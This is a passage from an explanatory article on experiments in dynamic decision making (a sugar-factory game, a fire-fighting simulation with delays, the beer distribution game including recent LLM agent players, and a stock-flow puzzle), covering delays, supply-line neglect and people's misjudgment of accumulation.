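The same students also had limited control of the factory, and were on target in only about nine of the 30 rounds in their second block, when a perfect player would manage about 25. Buchner and colleagues simulated a manager who always employs 900 workers, whatever the output. This manager averaged 10.3 rounds on target, because the random shifts sometimes shrink the swing in output until it stays close to 9. Five students said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. A player who did this could get a respectable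 score without learning anything about the factory, and would therefore do badly on the questionnaire.

Some players do learn from experience, though, and Dienes and Fahey tested whether they are aware of what they remember. They trained 20 people on the factory for 80 rounds, then showed them every possible output, one at a time, and asked how many workers they would employ. Participants chose well for 26 percent of the outputs they had seen in training and 7 percent of those they had not. They were also asked whether each output had come up before. People who failed to recognize an output were about as likely to choose the right workforce for it as people who recognized it. Dienes and Fahey concluded that the players' memory of what to do was implicit, meaning they could use it without recalling where it came from.

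They also cite a 1990 study by Squire and Frambach, who found that people with amnesia initially learned such tasks as well as people without it. This fits the idea that control can improve without conscious recall. However, the recognition test shows only whether a player remembers seeing a particular output. Someone could forget seeing an output of 7,000 tons and still be aware of the rule of thumb they were using.

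*Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* (Sævland and Norman, 2016) tested awareness during the game instead of afterward. The 66 participants played online at home, in one sitting or over five days. Before seeing each result, they rated how confident they were that it would be on target. The researchers excluded 13 people who had barely changed the computer's random suggestions for the workforce. Among the rest, hits rose from 2.9 out of 19 in the first block to more than 4.2 in each of the last three. Random choices would have produced about 2.4 hits, and perfect play almost 16. Spreading the game over five days made no difference.

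On average, players were no more confident before hits than before misses. Nine were more confident before hits, but the finding that players improved held without them. The result supports Berry and Broadbent's claim that people can get better without knowing quite what they are doing right, although the improvement was small. The random shifts would also weaken any link between confidence and success, since they can turn a good decision into a miss.

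In *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*, Costea, Jurchiș and colleagues (2022) point out that such ratings measure whether people know that a particular response will work, not whether they know the rule behind it. They also say that a questionnaire at the end may partly measure what people have forgotten. Their alternative is to ask people after each response whether they guessed, followed an intuition, applied a rule or remembered a similar case.

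The evidence for two competing learning systems is therefore weak. There is better support for the more modest claim that people can learn what to do in particular situations without learning a rule they could state or apply elsewhere. Models based on remembered cases can reproduce much of this learning without assuming that the player understands the system.

This kind of knowledge transfers poorly to other tasks. In 1988 experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that practice on one task did not help people with another that had the same equation but a different story, such as a transport system instead of a computer person, even when they were told how the two were related. Geddes had people move from Clegg to a sugar factory. Those who had looked for the pattern carried over what they had learned, provided that the new task was no more complicated, but those who had practiced controlling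 Clegg did not.

A European research project reached a similar conclusion about systems such as chemical plants and power stations. According to its summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, people can control a system by knowing which actions to take, even if they don't know its structure, but knowledge of the structure is more useful for new problems. The project recommends teaching operators the principles and showing them more information than they need for the immediate task. Both matter more as a system becomes more complex and has more possible states, because operators are then more likely to face a state they have never seen.

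## Fighting simulated forest fires with delayed feedback

Brehmer's group in Sweden studied delays like the one that hid the rule governing the harder of Berry and Broadbent's computer people. In *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, Brehmer (1989) notes that operators of some industrial processes may not see the effect of an action until hours later. Whether people can control such a process depends on how well they cope with the delay.

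NEWFIRE, the fire-chief simulation, runs on a clock, which updated the picture every 10 or 20 seconds in the experiments below. Beside the map, the chief can read the wind's strength and direction and messages from the units, such as "Mobilizing" or "Fighting fire". A unit automatically starts fighting a fire in its square, but adding a second unit does not put the fire out faster. The chief therefore has to cover every burning square and can't make up for a late start by sending several units to one square. A trial ends when the fire is out, the whole forest has burned or the fire has reached the base.

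*Networked Fire Chief* (Omodei, Elliott and colleagues, 2005), which introduces a later Australian simulation, distinguishes physical fidelity from psychological fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation reproduces the mental demands of the job. NEWFIRE has little physical fidelity, since its colored squares look little like a real fire, but its chief shares a basic problem with a real one, because the fire keeps growing while help is on the way.

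### Three kinds of delay

In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three delays that can occur between a decision and news of its result. Dead time is the interval between giving an order and the moment it begins to take effect, as when a crew waits before setting out. A time constant is the time a process takes once it has begun. In NEWFIRE, it depends on how fast the units get going, travel and put out fire. The third is a reporting delay, the time between an effect and the moment the chief learns of it. For example, a unit may have finished its work but is still reported as fighting the fire.

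The three kinds of delay call for different responses, though they look alike to the chief, who gives an order, waits and then sees a result. To allow for a time constant, the chief must send enough units for the fire as it will be when they arrive. To allow for dead time, the chief must remember which orders have not yet taken effect. If reports are late, the chief must work out where the units are now from where they were earlier.

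NEWFIRE shows the time constants on the map, where the chief can watch a blue square move slowly toward a red one while the fire spreads. It does not show dead time or the age of a report. If a unit has not moved, the chief may wonder whether it is about to leave or whether the click failed. People have to infer these delays by comparing when they gave orders with when they saw results, while the wind and the other units also change the situation.

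### How delay turns correction into oscillation

A short calculation shows why an unnoticed delay does so much damage. Suppose that someone is trying to hold a system at a target, and that the error is its distance from the target. At each step, the person corrects a fraction *k* of the error as it was *d* steps earlier:

*error at next step = error now − k × error d steps ago*

With no delay, correcting by *k* times the error at each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.8, a fifth of the error remains after one step. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the person overshoots every time, but by less each time. If *k* is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

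With a delay of one step and *k* above 0.25, the error swings around zero, and the swings change in size by a factor of √*k* per step, so they shrink only if *k* is below 1. With a delay of two steps, they shrink only if *k* is below about 0.62. For a delay of *d* steps, the limit is 2 × sin(90° / (2*d* + 1)), which falls as the delay grows.

The table shows what happens when someone always corrects 80 percent of the error they see. The error is zero until step 0, when it becomes 100.

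| Step | No delay | Delay of one step | Delay of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 |
| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 129 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |

The system swings but eventually settles with a one-step delay, while the same rule makes the swings grow when the delay is two steps. The person never tries to correct more than the error they see, but three corrections of 80 arrive for a single error of 100. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* likewise attributes overreaction to people ignoring the lag and correcting again too soon.

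One remedy is to correct less at each step. The bather with the long pipe, who corrected half the shortfall with a two-second delay, was just below the limit, so the water level would eventually have settled. A faster remedy is to subtract the corrections already on their way before deciding on a new one. With a two-step delay and *k* at 0.8, the error then stays at 100 until step 2 and falls to 20, 4 and 1. But this works only if the person knows that there is a delay and roughly how long it is. (Players of the beer distribution game face this problem with goods they have ordered but not received.)

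### The first delay experiments

In Brehmer's early fire-fighting experiments, people coped well with time constants but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest this is because people can see time constants but have to infer the other two.

According to Hsiao and Richardson's review of 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997, Brehmer gave separate groups the same task with and without delays in a 1990 experiment, and found that delays made control worse and decisions slower. In 1991, however, Brehmer and Allard found no such increase in decision time. They also found that people did not make good use of delegation when feedback was late. Letting a unit at the fire make some decisions would shorten the delay, because the unit can see what is happening without waiting for a report. Practice did not change how much people delegated.

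In 1995, Brehmer compared a fire that kept spreading in real time with one that advanced only when the participant made a decision, and found no difference in performance. Hsiao and Richardson suspect that the delays in this task harmed performance enough to hide any effect of real-time spread. They also mention one exception to the general finding that delays impair control, a 1978 study by Broadbent and Aston in which lagged effects did not impair it.

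### Do people learn how long things take?

People might have succeeded with time constants because they learned to judge how far a fire would spread before help arrived, or just because they sent as many units as they could. To find out which, Brehmer and Nählinder compared fires that needed different numbers of units.

In their first experiment, ten students each fought fires in 28 scenarios. In eight of these, the fire started one or two squares from the nearest unit, which could put it out alone. In another eight, it started five or six squares away, and four squares would be burning by the time the units arrived. The other 12 scenarios, seven of which had two fires, made it harder to guess what was coming and gave the students a reason to keep some units back.

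The students sent about 3.2 units to the fires that needed one and about 4.2 to the fires that needed four. On average, they lost one square to a near fire, as they would have with perfect orders. They lost 5.7 squares to a distant fire, although perfect orders would have limited the loss to four.

The students may also have sent more units than necessary to the distant fires. Those fires needed four units only if the units set out from the base, and the students had moved nearly all of theirs away from it in the 40 seconds before each fire started. Some of their orders came after the fire had begun to spread, and they had more time to give orders when a fire burned longer. Brehmer and Nählinder think that the students had trouble predicting where the fire would go, since they lost extra forest despite sending enough units.

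In the second experiment, 40 students faced 20 scenarios each and could not move any units until a fire started. The screen also showed a running cost. A unit cost nothing while idle, 2 money units per time step while moving and 4 while fighting a fire.

This time, the students sent as many units to near fires as to distant ones in the first time step. With practice, the average rose from 1.6 units in the first five scenarios to 2.5 in the last five. Because 2.5 is also the average of the ideal numbers for the two kinds of fire, one and four, the overall figure would suggest perfect judgment even though the students did not adjust for distance. The students who lost the least forest sent more units at once to both near and distant fires than the others did, but were no better at telling the fires apart.

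The students in the second experiment lost the base in 84 of 800 scenarios, compared with two of 280 in the first. In the last block, they lost an average of 38 squares per scenario, compared with two in the first experiment. The difference in squares is exaggerated because Brehmer and Nählinder counted all 324 squares as lost whenever the base burned in the second experiment, but left such scenarios out of the average in the first. This rule alone adds about 34 squares to the average over the whole second experiment.

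The ban on moving units early probably explains much of the increase in lost bases, but the clock also ran twice as fast, and the cost display may have discouraged students from sending enough units. The second experiment also counted only the units sent in the first time step, so a student who sent two units immediately and two more a little later would seem not to have noticed that the fire was distant. A cleaner test would have imposed the ban on only some students and kept everything else the same.

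Brehmer and Elg gave people a better chance to learn. Forty-six students in Uppsala practiced on 60 fires, each of which needed either one unit or two. The students gave only the opening orders. If the orders were right, the program displayed "good", and if not, it showed the correct solution and played it out. In one group, 80 percent of the practice fires needed two units, and in the other, 80 percent needed one. The students then faced 30 test fires without feedback, half needing one unit and half needing two.

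| Practice fires | Sent two units when two were necessary | Sent two units when one was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit fires | 92% | 49% |
| Mostly one-unit fires | 73% | 16% |

Both groups sent two units much more often to the fires that needed them, so they had learned something about the time constants. They chose the right number for more than 70 percent of the test fires, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The mix of practice fires also affected their choices, even though both groups took the same test.

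Brehmer and Elg think that students who were unsure followed a rule of "better safe than sorry". Two units can always put out a one-unit fire, but a single unit will lose control of a two-unit fire. This explanation fits the group that had practiced mostly on two-unit fires better than it fits the other group, which sent too few units to 27 percent of the larger fires and too many to only 16 percent of the smaller ones.

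### Working around the delay

Brehmer and Nählinder regard moving the units early as a sensible way to avoid a difficult judgment. If the units are already spread out, every fire becomes much like a near fire, and the chief no longer has to predict how far each one will spread. Many American cities similarly require fire stations to be within a set number of minutes of any house. The researchers suggest that people understand the general lesson, to respond quickly and with many units, and have trouble only with the exact quantities. They leave open whether the students were unable to learn the quantities or were satisfied with what they could achieve without them.

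The students could send three units where one would do because they had eight units and usually only one fire. With more fires or fewer units, the same workaround could leave part of the forest unprotected. Brehmer and Nählinder showed students the running cost in the second experiment but did not report how much the students spent, so the cost of overreacting is unknown.

A forceful response is also safer against a fire than in many other systems, because the chief wants no fire at all and cannot overshoot that target. Reacting as forcefully to a low water level or a cold room means choosing a large *k*, which produces the growing swings in the table if the delay is long enough.

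In *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, Güss, Tuason and Orduña counted errors in Winfire and also examined whether responding early and in force was associated with success. Their 103 students in the Philippines each had 12 trucks and helicopters to fight 15 fires in 11 minutes. The students saved 50 percent of the forest in their first run and 63 percent in their second. If they had done nothing, 45 percent would have survived.

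In that second run, the amount of forest saved correlated at 0.58 with the number of helicopters and 0.55 with the number of trucks that students sent within ten seconds of a fire's start. It correlated at 0.31 with spreading units out in advance or ordering them to patrol, which lets them look for fires by themselves. The total number of commands had no significant correlation with success. However, the same fires started in the same places in both runs, so some students may have placed their units well because they remembered where the fires would be.

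Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger explain in *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario* that military commanders' orders take time to affect a battle, and news of changes takes time to reach them. Commanders therefore have to act on predictions, which is called feedforward control, and use feedback to correct for what they did not foresee.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether advice improves such predictions by having 22 students without military experience defend an airfield ten times in a commercial video game. Before each battle, one group read ten pieces of advice from an army officer with 22 years of experience. The advice did not reliably improve their predictions or chances of winning, although they won faster than the other group in the last five battles. With only nine people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.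 It also did not vary the delays, so it cannot show whether advice helps more when feedback is late.

In the two experiments in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, experienced managers and other participants ran a simulated service firm in which more than one strategy could work. Longer delays drew both groups toward strategies that produced results quickly. People who settle for a quick strategy may never find out if a slower one would have earned more.

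## Ordering stock in the beer distribution game

In NEWFIRE, people had to work out how long some delays lasted. Players of the beer distribution game know from the start that deliveries take weeks, but most still order too much while they wait. MIT developed the game to teach management students about economic dynamics, and thousands of people have played it, from high school students to chief executives.

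### Four links and one change in demand

Each of the four players runs one link in a supply chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Only the factory always waits the same time, because it can brew any amount.

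Every week, a player pays 50 cents for each case in stock and $1 for each case in the backlog, meaning beer that the next link has ordered but the player cannot yet deliver. The team tries to minimize its total cost. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each link starts with 12 cases. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

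Sterman (1987; journal version 1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analyzed 11 games played by 44 MIT students and business executives. Each player put $1 into a pot for the team with the lowest cost. Sterman had records of 48 games but left out those with serious bookkeeping errors. These games tended to have the widest swings, so the remaining sample probably makes the players' performance look slightly better than it was.

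In nearly every game, the retailer's stock ran down first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. As their stock fell, players ordered more. The largest backlog of unfilled orders averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, and stock climbed to an average peak of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 on average, and the factory's peaked in week 20, at an average of 32 cases. The factory had raised its orders by 28 cases a week in response to a rise of four in customer demand. This growth in swings from the retailer to the factory is called the bullwhip effect.

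The teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark. To get the benchmark, Sterman simulated a chain in which all four links followed the same simple ordering rule, which used only information the players had. He then searched for the rule settings that cost least.

### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players use a version of this rule too:

*order = expected demand + a × (target stock − stock) + b × (target supply line − supply line)*

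The supply line is what a player has ordered but not yet received. Any backlog counts as negative stock, and if the calculated order is below zero, the player orders nothing. The weight *a* is the share of the gap in stock that the player tries to close each week, and *b* is the same for the supply line. The ratio *b*/*a* is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with a ratio of 1 counts a case on its way as much as a case in the warehouse, while a player with a ratio of 0 ignores every order until it arrives and so can order again to fill the same gap.

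Sterman estimated the weights separately for each player. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variance in a player's orders. The average player closed 26 percent of the gap in stock each week and counted 34 percent of the supply line. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the supply line. In the benchmark, every link closes the whole gap at once and counts the whole supply line.

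Sterman calls the underlying mistake a misperception of feedback, meaning that people's picture of the system leaves out delays and the effects of their own decisions. The mistake appears in the rule as a low *b* and a target supply line that is too small. Sterman assumes that beer takes at least four weeks to arrive after it is ordered, so a link that sells four cases a week needs at least 16 cases on order. The players' decisions implied a target of only about eight.

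After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch how much beer customers had bought each week. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell to between zero and 12. They blamed customers for a swing that the supply chain itself had produced, and many said they could do better by forecasting demand more accurately.

The weights describe how people ordered but don't show what they were thinking. A player who forgot about the supply line could have the same *b* as one who remembered it but doubted that it would arrive.

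### Twelve weeks of orders

Suppose a factory has 12 cases in stock and its distributor has been ordering four a week. From week 1, the distributor orders eight a week. The factory manager notices immediately and expects eight from then on. Each week, the manager receives the beer ordered three weeks earlier, ships eight cases and then decides how much to brew. The manager wants 12 cases in stock and closes two thirds of any gap.

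A manager who ignores the supply line orders:

*8 + ⅔ × (12 − stock)*

A manager who counts it orders:

*8 + ⅔ × (12 − stock) + ⅔ × (16 − supply line)*

The target is 16 because two earlier orders of eight should be on their way whenever the manager makes a decision. The table rounds orders to whole cases.

| Week | Stock, supply line ignored | Order | Stock, supply line counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
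| 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Both managers have an empty warehouse in week 3. The first has 24 cases on the way and orders another 16. The second has 27 on the way and orders nine. By week 8, the first manager has more than twice the target stock and orders nothing, which empties the warehouse again four weeks later. With this delay, correcting two thirds of the gap is slightly more than enough to keep the swings from dying out, as in the delay calculation for the fire-fighting experiments.

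The second manager places the larger order in week 1, because the supply line is too short for the new level of demand. A manager who counts the supply line can safely react strongly. Closing the whole gap at once would work even better here, with an order of 20 cases in week 1 and eight every week after that.

Two of the factories in Sterman's sample came close to these extremes. The manager of the Grizzly factory closed 65 percent of the gap each week and ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from four to 20 cases, this manager's rose from four to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock with almost no demand for them. The manager of the Suds factory counted the whole supply line and closed 35 percent of the gap each week. Its distributor's orders reached 50 cases, but the factory's own orders varied less than the distributor's.

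### The same mistake without teammates

In a companion experiment, which Sterman summarizes, people played alone and decided how much to invest in a simulated economy. They had complete information and as much time as they wanted, and nothing outside their control was oscillating, but they still produced large cycles. The same kind of rule explained 85 percent of the variance in their decisions, and they again failed to allow for what they had already ordered.

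A later experiment added a market and gave people a chance to learn. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) had 122 students, most of them in MIT's MBA program, launch a new product in five simulated markets. In each of a market's 40 quarters, the students set a price and a target for production capacity, which took about a year to adjust. Buyers told other people about the product, so sales grew increasingly fast until most potential customers had one. Sales then fell to the level of replacement purchases.

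One student in the hardest version of the market kept expanding capacity and vowing "never to add again". The student's capacity target eventually reached 5 million units a quarter, although orders had already peaked at 2.7 million. The student wrote "Fire the CEO" in the log after the firm had lost $475 million by quarter 21.

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a deliberately naive strategy. It projected the latest sales growth forward, aimed for half the market and set prices at a fixed margin above cost. It did not account for market saturation, but it still earned more than the students in 492 of 565 markets.

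The researchers also varied how strongly word of mouth drove sales and how often buyers replaced the product. With weak word of mouth and frequent replacement, students earned an average of $605 million, compared with $922 million for the naive strategy. With strong word of mouth and rare replacement, the naive strategy still made $229 million, but the students lost $121 million. The second market was harder, but the students also fell further behind the naive strategy. Many had brought the bust closer by charging low prices during the boom, when they already could not meet demand.

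With practice, the students' average profit rose from 13 percent of the naive strategy's in the first market to 63 percent in the fifth, but Paich and Sterman found no sign that they got better at handling the hard markets in particular. The students increasingly based capacity on what they remembered of earlier markets and less on current sales. This worked because the potential market was the same size each time. A manager launching a different product would have no such memory to rely on. Five markets may also be too few for people to learn how the system works.

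### What happens when researchers remove other causes

Economists have identified four business practices that can produce the bullwhip effect even when managers behave sensibly. Managers may forecast from recent orders, order in large batches, buy ahead when prices are low, or inflate their orders when a supplier is rationing goods. The standard beer game excludes most of these, since prices are fixed, players order every week and each supplier has only one customer. But players still have to forecast, because they do not know what customers will buy.

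*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which every player knew that customers bought a random number of cases from zero to eight. The bullwhip effect remained, and Croson and Donohue traced part of it to players not fully counting the supply line. This strengthens Sterman's explanation, because uncertainty about the pattern of customer demand cannot account for the whole effect.

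Croson and Donohue also found that orders varied less when players could see how much stock the other links had. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 replication at two American universities. The typical variation in orders fell at both, but the difference was statistically significant at only one.

Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, challenged the pessimistic idea that people lack the mental ability to handle complex dynamic systems. They had 20 people play the distributor in 20 games of 52 weeks each, with a computer playing the other positions in the supply chain. The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the last.

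Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. In the first game, they mentioned their own stock or backlog about 17 times on average and the supply line only twice. By the last, they mentioned their stock five times and the supply line almost seven times. They also talked more about what would happen next.

Some of that planning may have come from learning the pattern of demand. In every game, the wholesaler's demand rose from four to eight, fell back to four, dropped to two and returned to four. Fu and Gonzalez shifted each change by up to two weeks, so players could not memorize the exact dates, but they could learn the order of the changes. The computer-run links also never placed panic orders. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to manage one link when the rest of the chain is steady, which is easier than learning alongside three other beginners.

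Professional experience seems to help less than practice at the game. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) covers ten years of games with more than 270 players. These players did worse than Sterman's, although many of them managed ranches and other natural resources, where delays are often long. The college students, who were younger, were quicker than the managers to cut their orders when they had too much stock.

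### Understanding, attention or distrust

A second experiment by Fu and Gonzalez suggests that attention is part of the problem. They removed most of the information about other links from the screen, but kept the supply line, the player's own stock, the wholesaler's orders and the demand facing the retailer. A new group of 20 people spent an average of $218 in their first game, about 40 percent less than the first group. By around the tenth game, the two groups were doing equally well. The first group evidently learned to find the relevant numbers for themselves, but it took them hundreds of decisions.

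Distrust can make matters worse. In a game with four people, a player whose supplier has run out cannot be sure when the beer will come, or whether the others will order sensibly. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which large orders and late deliveries led players to hoard stock or order more than they needed. In other experiments, keeping some extra stock as protection against teammates' mistakes made orders steadier. But distrust is not necessary for the basic error, since people playing the investment game had no teammates to distrust and still neglected what they had ordered.

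However, paying better attention does not give people a full understanding of the system. The students who launched new products had plenty of figures and could graph any of them, but they did not learn to deal with a stronger boom. Most beer game players also believed that customer demand had oscillated, which is a mistake about causes as well as a failure to look at one number. The evidence is consistent with people watching the wrong things because their understanding is shallow, and with distrust adding to the swings once deliveries run late. Practice with the same system can correct what people watch without giving them an understanding they can apply to other systems.

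### AI agents as players

Since at least 2024, researchers have also given the game to AI agents, AI models that take a sequence of actions toward a goal instead of giving a single answer. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, August 2025) tested five models on several inventory tasks. GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model avoided some typical human biases when stocking up for a single sales period, but did poorly at avoiding the bullwhip effect.

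In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported games played by DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. As in Croson and Donohue's experiment, the players were given the range of customer demand. Orders still varied more at links closer to the factory, and all four models gave the supply line less weight than stock. Their orders were steadier than people's, though, with a median variance between 12 and 23, compared with 20 and 31 for the two groups of people in the 2023 replication. Putting a stronger model in charge of one link above the retailer lowered that link's cost but raised the cost of the whole chain. Showing the agents one another's stock reduced the swings in orders for every model.

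AI agents can also run the supply chain at a much lower cost than human teams. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Without special preparation, chains run by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 33 percent less than the students' chains, and those run by Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B cost 77 percent less. But each model's results varied widely over 30 runs of the same 25-week game.

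| Model | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Customers bought the same amounts in every run, so the variation came from the agents. A slightly different order early in the game changed the stock and backlog that later decisions depended on, and the differences grew over time and with each step up the supply chain toward the factory. This happened even when customers bought four cases every week.

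Long and colleagues first asked Qwen-3 for each order 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer. This did not make the runs more alike, which suggests that the model lacked a sound way of ordering and was not just making occasional slips. A spending limit cut the relative variation for Qwen-3 from 26 to 12 percent and the cost of the worst run by 45 percent. It also lowered the average cost, although Long and colleagues give two figures for the saving, 3 percent and 22 percent.

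Training produced the lowest costs. The researchers had Qwen-3 play many simulated games and reinforced the orders that led to lower costs. One model learned from all four positions in the chain, and a separate copy of it then ran each one. When the researchers instead trained a different model for each position, using only that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

The method an agent uses to make decisions can matter as much as the model. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, September 2026), AI agents ran only the retailer, and fixed formulas ran the other links. With DeepSeek-V3, the total cost ranged from about 19,000 to 56,000 depending on the method. Having several copies of the model discuss each decision gave the lowest cost, but with GPT-4.1 it gave the highest cost of the nine methods tested.

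The most recent experiment, by Joo and colleagues in November 2026, used newer models. It placed a port between the factory and the importer, the next link in the chain, and added the threat of a typhoon. The table shows costs when the port stayed open and nobody received a warning. The first row shows results for a simple rule of always ordering enough to bring stock plus supply line back to a fixed level. The last row shows results for Sterman's rule with the average weights of his human players.

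| Who places the orders | Cost | Share of the supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 593 | All |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 27% at most |
| Sterman's rule with human weights | 1,284 | 34% |

All four models did better than the rule with human weights, and on average their orders varied less than customer demand at every link. Each prompt stated the size of the supply line, which gave them some help. Sonnet counted even less of the supply line than Sterman's players did, but it avoided large swings because it closed less than a tenth of any gap in stock each day. The extra cost came mainly from holding too much stock.

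A typhoon warning that gave a 50 percent chance of the port closing for three days upset this balance. An update later changed the chance to 70 or 30 percent. The best response that Joo and colleagues tested was for the importer alone to stock up slightly, which saved a little on average. The AI agents stocked up at other links too, and the warning raised the average cost of all four chains, by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The test used just ten patterns of customer demand, and only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant.

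Stocking up did not help on average, even when the port closed. In Sonnet's chain, the wholesaler kept ordering from the importer before and during the closure, when the importer could get nothing through the port. When a closure followed a 70 percent warning, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it would have been with no warning.

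## Judging how many people are in a department store

In the department store task, people look at a graph and answer four questions. Most get the last two wrong, even though they don't have to control anything or cope with delays, teammates and unknown demand, as players of the beer game did.

The graph covers 30 minutes. One line shows how many people enter the store each minute, and the other shows how many leave. Entries peak in minute 4, exits peak in minute 21, and the lines cross in minute 13. Participants answer four questions: when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the most people were in the store, and when the fewest were. They can also tick a box to say that the answer can't be determined.

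The puzzle requires no arithmetic. The number of people in the store rises while more people enter than leave, and falls once more leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest when the lines cross, in minute 13, and emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines before they cross is the number of people gained, and the area after they cross is the number lost. The second area is clearly larger, so the store is emptiest in minute 30.

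A shorter version, with the numbers below, has the same solution. The last column is there only to check the answer.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | People in the store compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −3 |
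| 11 | 10 | 15 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −12 |

In *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave the 30-minute puzzle to 173 students at the start of a graduate course at MIT. All of them had studied calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered (96 percent) and left (95 percent). But only 44 percent knew when the store was fullest, and 31 percent knew when it was emptiest.

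Many students gave the same wrong answers. Asked to name the minute when the store was fullest, 29 percent chose minute 8, when the net inflow (people entering minus people leaving) was greatest. Asked when it was emptiest, 30 percent chose minute 17, when the net outflow was greatest. Cronin and colleagues call this error stock-flow failure, which means misjudging how a stock behaves even when its inflow and outflow are plainly shown.

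### Making the puzzle easier

The students might have had trouble with the amount of data or with the graph. Cronin and colleagues therefore gave the 12-minute version to 271 students in a later year of the same course, with the data shown as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written list.

| Display | Knew when the store was fullest | Knew when it was emptiest | Share of wrong answers about the fullest store that chose the greatest net inflow |
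|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% | 44% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% | 16% |
| Table | 54% | 45% | 3% |
| Written list | 47% | 42% | 6% |

Students with a table or a list did no better than those with a graph. The bar graph may have helped a little, but its advantage over the line graph was not statistically significant. Together, the four groups scored 56 and 46 percent on the two questions, somewhat better than the first class. Having less data may have helped, although the two classes took the test in different years.

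A more familiar setting did not clearly help either. Forty-seven undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University were given the original graph, described as showing a store, a bathtub, or two cars whose speeds determined the distance between them. Overall, 28 percent correctly identified when the stock was highest, as did 23 percent of the bathtub group. But each group had only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a sizable benefit.

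To test whether people were not trying, the researchers told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, but otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 percent knew when the store was fullest and 13 percent when it was emptiest, no better than a group with no such incentive. The experimenter marked the wrong answers and let them try again. On the second attempt, only four of the 27 people who had been wrong about when the store was fullest got it right. By the sixth, more than 80 percent had solved each question, but the rest never did. Many participants could not believe their first answers were wrong.

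The most telling experiment began by giving 37 undergraduates an even simpler task. Each minute, ten people enter a store that starts out empty and five leave, and the students write down how many people are inside at the end of each of the first five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. They had worked out the change in each minute but had not added the changes up.

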